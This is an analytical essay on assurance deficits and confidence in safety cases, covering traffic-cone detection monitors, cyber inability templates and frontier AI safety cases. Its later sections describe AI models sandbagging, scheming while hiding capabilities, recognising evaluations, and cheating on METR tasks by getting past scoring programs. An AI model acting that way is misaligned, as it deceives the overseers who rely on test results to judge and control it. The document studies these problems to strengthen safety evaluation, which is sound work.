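The 0.98 published in the last row is too high. The assumptions hold with an expected probability of 0.911, in which case the function succeeds 97.9% of the time. In the remaining 8.9% of cases it should succeed half the time. The combined probability is therefore 0.94, and the lower end of the interval falls to about 0.80. The published figure fits a base rate of about 0.98 for the top claim instead of 0.5, and this base rate seems to come from the test results. Using it in effect assumes that the function works as well outside its limits as within them, for which there is no evidence.

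Even with the lower figure, the structure helps the team decide which deficit to work on. A detector that never missed a sign under normal conditions would raise 0.94 only to 0.96. A switch-off mechanism that works nine times in ten would raise it to 0.97, though the team would have to test the mechanism.

The resilience claim partly serves the same purpose as the 2011 claim that the safety argument is not very sensitive to a deficit, but it is part of the main argument, where a missing safeguard is hard to overlook. Herd and colleagues cite the 2011 method but object that its confidence arguments do not produce a number.

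### Changing the figure after release

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a system in use by attaching safety performance indicators to claims. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and means a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim still holds.

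They try it in a simulator on a program that detects traffic cones. In tests before release it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. The researchers add some uncertainty by judgement, because they may know little about the quality of the test data. The revision then works like this:

1. For each frame, the monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector missed. Half or more counts as a violation.
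2. After ten frames, it turns the counts into an opinion. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Seven good and three bad frames give a belief of 0.58 and a disbelief of 0.25.
3. It combines this opinion with the existing one about the detector, which reduces the uncertainty.
4. If there were violations, it moves some belief to disbelief immediately, in proportion to the evidence of violation.

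The last step deliberately departs from ordinary statistics, in which adding seven successes and three failures to the test results would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.55%. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want violations to reduce confidence quickly and good performance to restore it slowly. In the simulation, belief fell when the detector missed several cones, probably because other objects hid them, and then recovered gradually. After a short drive at night, much of the uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected little evidence.

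An indicator adds a check that can reopen the decision to accept a deficit at release. Suppose a manufacturer accepts that it has few pictures of cones in heavy rain. Under the older approach, the record might name a date or event for reviewing that decision. With an indicator, poor detection in the rain would lower confidence in the claim, and the manufacturer could switch the function off in the rain until it has retrained the model. An operational claim point marks a similar dependence on what happens in use, but has no figure attached.

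The published monitor would need changes before anyone relied on it for this. It counts a frame as a success if the detector finds six cones out of ten, so a detector that missed 40% of cones in every frame would cause no violations, and confidence in it would rise. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would increase confidence that the car can detect them.

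The simulator provides the true position of every cone. The manufacturer of a real car would need another source of truth, such as a second sensor or people who check recordings, and would have to justify trusting that source. The researchers also assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, which is false if a parked lorry hides the same cones for several seconds.

An assurance deficit stays hidden when it affects the indicator meant to reveal it. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that clinicians were already using when a new hazard emerged. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue. A monitor that counted correct diagnoses would have recorded this as a success. Dealing with the problem required revisiting the hazard analysis, and patients bear the risk until that is done.

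### Judgements inside the numbers

Small choices of wording can matter more than test results. If one expert's choice of phrase had led Herd and colleagues to put the expected probability of their assumptions at 0.8 instead of 0.911, the corrected figure for the top claim would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.88, a larger change than perfect detection would have produced. They acknowledge that no formal method can guarantee the confidence it calculates.

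Someone also has to set the threshold for acceptance. Neither of the subjective logic papers gives a figure above which a car may go on the road. AMLAS suggests looking to existing systems, standards and the views of experts and users, and the stop-sign example uses a careful and competent human driver as a possible benchmark. People will disagree about how much better than such a driver a machine should be, particularly when its mistakes differ from human ones.

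Consultants at Adelard wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) put doubts about learned components into the argument as defeaters, and allow for calculating the confidence that remains. But they call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic, and expect that in many cases people will simply judge whether the doubts are still significant.

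The hardest judgement may be deciding what counts as unsafe, before anything is measured. Researchers who applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, had trouble defining the safety requirements because both the illness and its treatment are so uncertain. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments were unsafe before they could set limits for the model.

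## Assurance deficits in frontier AI safety cases

The AI Clinician has one job, so its assessors could at least discuss which treatments it must never recommend. People use frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, for so many purposes that no developer can list every way in which a model might cause harm. Safety cases for these models have therefore dealt mostly with a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

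A safety case has to show that releasing a model in a particular way does not pose an unacceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, sketches the simplest form, an inability argument. The developer names dangerous capabilities, called red lines, and gives evidence that the model falls short of each one. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case with this structure would be sound, even for near-term systems. Once a model crosses a red line, the inability argument fails, and the developer has to argue instead that safeguards hold or that the model will reliably behave well despite what it can do.

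### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They use Adelard's Claims-Argument-Evidence notation, and their main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For conventional attacks, the author supports it like this:

1. Choose risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, the system helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
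2. Replace the risk with proxy tasks that evaluators can score. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
3. Set a pass mark, based on how non-experts and apprentices score without the model's help.
4. Test the model in several set-ups, for example working alone or assisting human volunteers.
5. Show that the model scored no higher than an apprentice, and that the evaluators got the best out of it.

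The author needs to examine only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system which cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

Step 5 matters because a low score supports the case only if the model could not have done better. Evaluators may have used poor prompts, given the model too few tools or trained it too little on the task. The model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). York researchers would put the reasons for ruling these out in a confidence argument.

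The author cannot test for novel attacks, because nobody knows what they will look like. The template instead relies on monitoring and on procedures for revising the safety case and for taking the model offline in an emergency.

Goemans and colleagues leave three side-claims as assumptions without evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks. This is true by definition, but what falls into each category depends on how the author defines them, as with commanded and uncommanded infusions in the insulin pump. A familiar attack launched a thousand times as often is still conventional, but the template's tests measure the attacker's skill, not the number of attacks. Goemans and colleagues list this for further work.

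The other two assumptions could be false. One is that the choice of tasks and the pass mark are the only things that matter about the proxy tasks. The other is that weak testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score would be too low. The 2011 method would attach a claim point to each assumption and require someone to defend it.

The template also has eight defeaters, which are in effect a list of assurance deficits.

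| Defeater | What the template offers in response |
|---|---|
| A novel attack does its harm before monitoring can catch it | Nothing yet |
| Commercial pressure discourages the developer from shutting the model down | Nothing yet |
| Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the risk models omit them | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly | Outside review, or a standard for tasks |
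| Scores on separate tasks miss what the model can do by combining skills | Outside review, or a standard for tasks |
| Other people find better ways to use the model and do not publish them | A cautious pass mark |
| Attackers have better training data than the evaluators | A cautious pass mark |
| A scheming model hides its ability even after training on the task | Watch for sudden jumps between successive models |

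The list is good, but most entries don't justify accepting the deficit that remains. Two of them also rely on the same margin. Suppose secret techniques could raise a model's score by ten points and better data by another ten. A pass mark set 15 points below the danger level would cover either but not both. The safety case's author would have to add up everything that relies on the margin, and Goemans and colleagues do not say how large the margin should be.

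### Seven days to take a model offline

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's integrated method, to the template. They expand the part about novel attacks with an invented claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Three claims support it:

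- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of learning that the top claim is false.

A side-claim states that no time passes between these activities.

Barrett and colleagues then raise two defeaters and leave them unresolved. D1 is that attackers have gone undetected for many weeks. D2 is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure, even if it worked well in a rehearsal. Under Assurance 2.0, the seven-day claim and every claim above it therefore count as unsupported.

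Barrett and colleagues think D1 is quite likely to be right, since attackers try hard to avoid detection. To try out the rest of the method, they assume that only a minor doubt about the speed of detection remains. Assurance 2.0 lets a developer accept such a doubt after assessing its risk. But the developer chose monitoring because it could not foresee the attacks, so it cannot assess how likely they are or how much harm they would do if monitoring failed. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, which in York's terms means changing the design so that the doubt matters less.

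In another step of their example, Barrett and colleagues infer that an AI-enabled attack will cause less than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because no earlier novel attack caused more than that in the seven days after its detection. They do not mention that this leaves out the harm before detection, which D1 suggests could last for weeks. They do say that their example is not a strong argument and that reviewers could find more defeaters.

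To find assurance deficits, they recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They also provide a checklist, which includes checking whether the evidence depends on assuming the conclusion. This would happen if evaluators designed a test on the assumption that the model lacked the ability in question.

### What happened when they added numbers

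Barrett and colleagues give each part of the seven-day argument an invented probability and multiply them.

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Safety case updated within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No time passes between the activities | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

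The overall confidence is 0.17. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from one. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so this method does not guarantee any confidence.

Barrett and colleagues estimate that refuting D1 would raise the figure from 0.17 to 0.25, and that refuting D2 would raise it to 0.20. Refuting both would therefore give only 0.28. Even perfect evidence for all three claims would give just 0.40, because of the doubt in the four side-claims. A developer could spend a year collecting better evidence about its monitoring and still have a weak argument. The figures are invented, but the calculation is useful because it shows this limit, which is hard to see from the diagram alone.

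To reach 95% overall, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. In an argument with 50 parts, each would have to be about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures when the evidence involves judgements about the future, and even 95% may be too low for a serious hazard.

The method also penalises thoroughness. It treats every claim as independent and necessary, so adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total, even if the claim only makes explicit something the argument already assumed. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but corrections that depend on judgement are hard for an outsider to reproduce.

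To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. They used fifty copies of a small OpenAI language model as the experts, in roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users. The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them and 19% for the one about a scheming model.

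Repeated runs gave similar answers, with a typical spread of four to seven percentage points. This agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. The seven high figures are also too close together to show which defeater matters most.

Barrett and colleagues propose a formula for deciding which defeaters to investigate first:

(weight × probability + weight × impact) / (weight × effort)

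Probability is the chance that the defeater holds, and impact is how much refuting it would raise overall confidence. Each term has its own weight. With all weights set to one, D1 scores 1.38 and D2 scores 0.85. In both, impact adds less than 0.1 to a probability of about 0.7, so a defeater that hardly affects the conclusion could still rank near the top. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and recommend testing the weights. They also expect a team with few staff to give effort more weight, but this would not change the ranking, because the weight divides every score by the same number.

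They conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that the probabilities are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not as an absolute measure of confidence.

### Telling the person who decides

The executives who decide whether to release a model may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them a diagram with at least four ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. Agreement should count as high only if people with different incentives, such as regulators, have reviewed the case.

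They also suggest defining "unacceptable risk", for instance as a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum. They recommend describing a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because people take more risks when they hear the favourable version. They want someone other than the diagram's designers to test whether readers understand it.

This is sensible advice, but the fourth rating is a problem. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the first three ratings could be good while the calculated confidence is low, and they expect the executive to ask why. The answer would be that the method produces low figures for almost any large argument. Because the figure is fit only for comparisons, it does not belong on a page used to make a single decision.

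An executive also can't see from four ratings what the doubts are. A list of the three most serious deficits, with the reason for accepting each and the name of the person responsible, would be more useful. If the list included "managers may ignore the shutdown procedure", the executive would at least know that the doubt was about people in their position.

### York's methods applied to deception and weapons

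Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most work described as frontier AI safety cases neglects the safety case method. Their main complaint is that developers argue a model is safe because tests at the end found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. They also criticise the cyber template for supporting the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues had supplied some of that argument a year earlier.

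One example safety case, written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), starts from the claim that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events: CBRN-related output and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each, the argument is that there are sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The controls on CBRN output include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and restricting access to users whose identity the developer has checked.

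Feakins and colleagues name confidence assessment as a characteristic feature of safety cases and explain York's assurance claim points in the key to their diagrams, but they do not write out a confidence argument. The published diagram has one element about confidence, which concerns the completeness and relevance of the list of hazardous behaviours. That is a good place to start, since a missing hazard would undermine everything below it, but the diagram includes no reasons for the confidence.

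The evidence is also unfinished. One item would be a finding that interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, showed signs that the model knew it was being evaluated in under "X%" of examples. Others would be an "X%" improvement in some measure. Blanks are normal in a template, but the hard part would be justifying why a particular X is low enough, and that argument is missing.

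Feakins and colleagues say more about residual risk. A named risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it, and the developer records every action. In their CBRN example, the developer cannot remove all dangerous information from the training data, so it trains the model with human feedback and then adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The owner might then accept the increase in sycophancy that human feedback causes.

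This is a useful way to assign responsibility, but a residual risk is not the same as an assurance deficit. Sycophancy is a known side effect, whereas the developer does not know whether the filtering removed the information that matters most to a weapon-maker, and the example has no entry for this uncertainty.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite. They suggest that the ALARP test eases this problem, but no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss. Under ACARP, almost any evidence would likewise be worth its cost. The tests work only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm or sets a risk limit above which cost does not count.

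### An 11-hour model or a 270-hour model

A recent measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, shows what a frontier AI deficit record might contain. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model cheated. The lowest figure presumably treats cheating as failure and the highest as success.

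Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model like this cannot complete a dangerous project that would take an expert 40 hours. The lowest figure supports the claim and the other two contradict it. Even if the results are entirely trustworthy, there is doubt about whether they are appropriate evidence for this claim.

Counting a cheated task as a failure suits a company that wants to know how much honest work the model can do, but it is wrong for an inability claim, because the model might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success may be wrong too, since getting past a scoring program does not show that the model can do the work. In cybersecurity, though, finding an unintended way past a safeguard is close to the ability being tested.

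A 50% success rate is also a poor threshold for judging that a model can't do a task. If a model succeeds at a 40-hour project one time in ten, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of at least one success.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assertion affected | The time horizon is appropriate evidence that the model cannot complete a dangerous 40-hour project |
| Gap | Nobody knows how many of the tasks it cheated on the model could have done honestly |
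| Possible effect | The developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs |
| Action taken | Close the loopholes and repeat those tasks; measure success over many attempts |
| Residue | The model may find new loopholes, and the tasks may not resemble the dangerous project |
| Justification | None for the inability claim; until the new results arrive, the developer assumes the model is capable and relies on safeguards |
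| Owner | The executive who approves the release |
| Trigger for review | Results of the repeated tests, or a new version of the model or the tasks |

The entries are illustrative and do not come from METR or OpenAI. The justification entry matters most because here it changes the safety argument. A developer who recorded only "time horizon: 11.3 hours" could keep an inability argument that two of the three figures contradict.

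### A model that recognises the test

The other measurement is of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported in September 2025 that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. Feakins and colleagues cite another finding from the same study, that deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as a residual risk.

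Before accepting the low figure, the developer needs to know whether it reflects how the model behaves in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the test has affected the result. This is a flaw in how the evidence was produced, so it belongs under trustworthiness.

In an invented example, a model schemes in five of 1,000 tests and behaves well in another 206 while showing signs of recognising the test. The measured scheming rate is 0.5%, but the true rate would be 21.1% if the model would have schemed in all 206 without recognising the test. With 20 such cases instead of 206, the worst case would be 2.5%. The worst case is not a reasonable assumption, but the same measured rate is much weaker evidence of a low true rate when signs of test awareness are about ten times as common.

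Discarding the 206 tests would change the measured rate only to 0.6%, but the remaining tests may include others that the model recognised. Researchers often detect awareness from a model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The tests it recognises may also be the ones with the strongest temptations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assertion affected | The test results are trustworthy evidence of how often the model schemes |
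| Gap | Nobody knows how the model would have behaved in the tests it recognised |
| Possible effect | The developer accepts a rate of scheming that is far below the real one |
| Action taken | Make tests more like real use; compare behaviour with and without awareness; examine a sample of real use |
| Residue | Awareness that leaves no trace in the model's written reasoning |
| Justification | Monitoring and limits on what the model can do would prevent serious harm even at the worst-case rate |
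| Owner | A manager outside the team that trains the model |
| Trigger for review | Any new training run, or a higher rate of awareness |

The justification needs its own evidence. If the monitoring has been tried only on the same artificial tests, it has the same deficit it is supposed to justify accepting. The trigger also matters, because the rate changed tenfold within one training run, so a record from the beginning of the run would be out of date by the end.

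In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. A model has to recognise a test before it can strategically underperform on it, though recognition alone is not sandbagging. Anyone filling in their template today would need a record like this one for the inability argument too.

### What developers write down

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier developers already do much of the work. They publish evaluations, write about safety concerns, and issue system cards, which describe a model's risks and the measures against them. Feakins and colleagues compare this to keeping a hazard log, and call the acceptance of residual risk "implicit" in it. But if acceptance is only implicit, readers have to guess which doubts the company considered, who accepted them and why.

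OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is one of the more candid examples. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed, and paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

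That account covers the gap and the action taken. The failures were also counter-evidence against any claim that had relied on the old evaluations. York's method would require the company to re-examine each of those claims, including claims about other models that had passed the same evaluations. The company would also have to record what the new evaluations might miss and what would make it pause again.

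OpenAI (2026) published its company-wide *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that it uses only internally. It also draws on management standards such as ISO 42001. Goemans and colleagues treat audits against that standard as indirect evidence that evaluators tested a model properly. An author following the York approach could cite such an audit only at a particular claim point.

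The cyber template applies to releasing a model, but Goemans and colleagues expected safety cases to also be useful for deciding whether to start or continue training. OpenAI took up that subject in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad effects on reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

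A risk report, such as those Anthropic publishes, can record an assurance deficit as well as a safety case can, and it may be easier to write honestly because it does not have to conclude that the model is safe. However, a risk report can list uncertainties without connecting them to an argument. If a model sometimes recognises tests, this affects a claim about scheming differently from a claim about biology knowledge, so readers need to know which claims the company was relying on. The report can solve this by naming the affected claim next to each uncertainty.

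In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues found no established standards from which developers could derive their safety requirements. Developers therefore decide for themselves which doubts to publish and how much justification each doubt needs.
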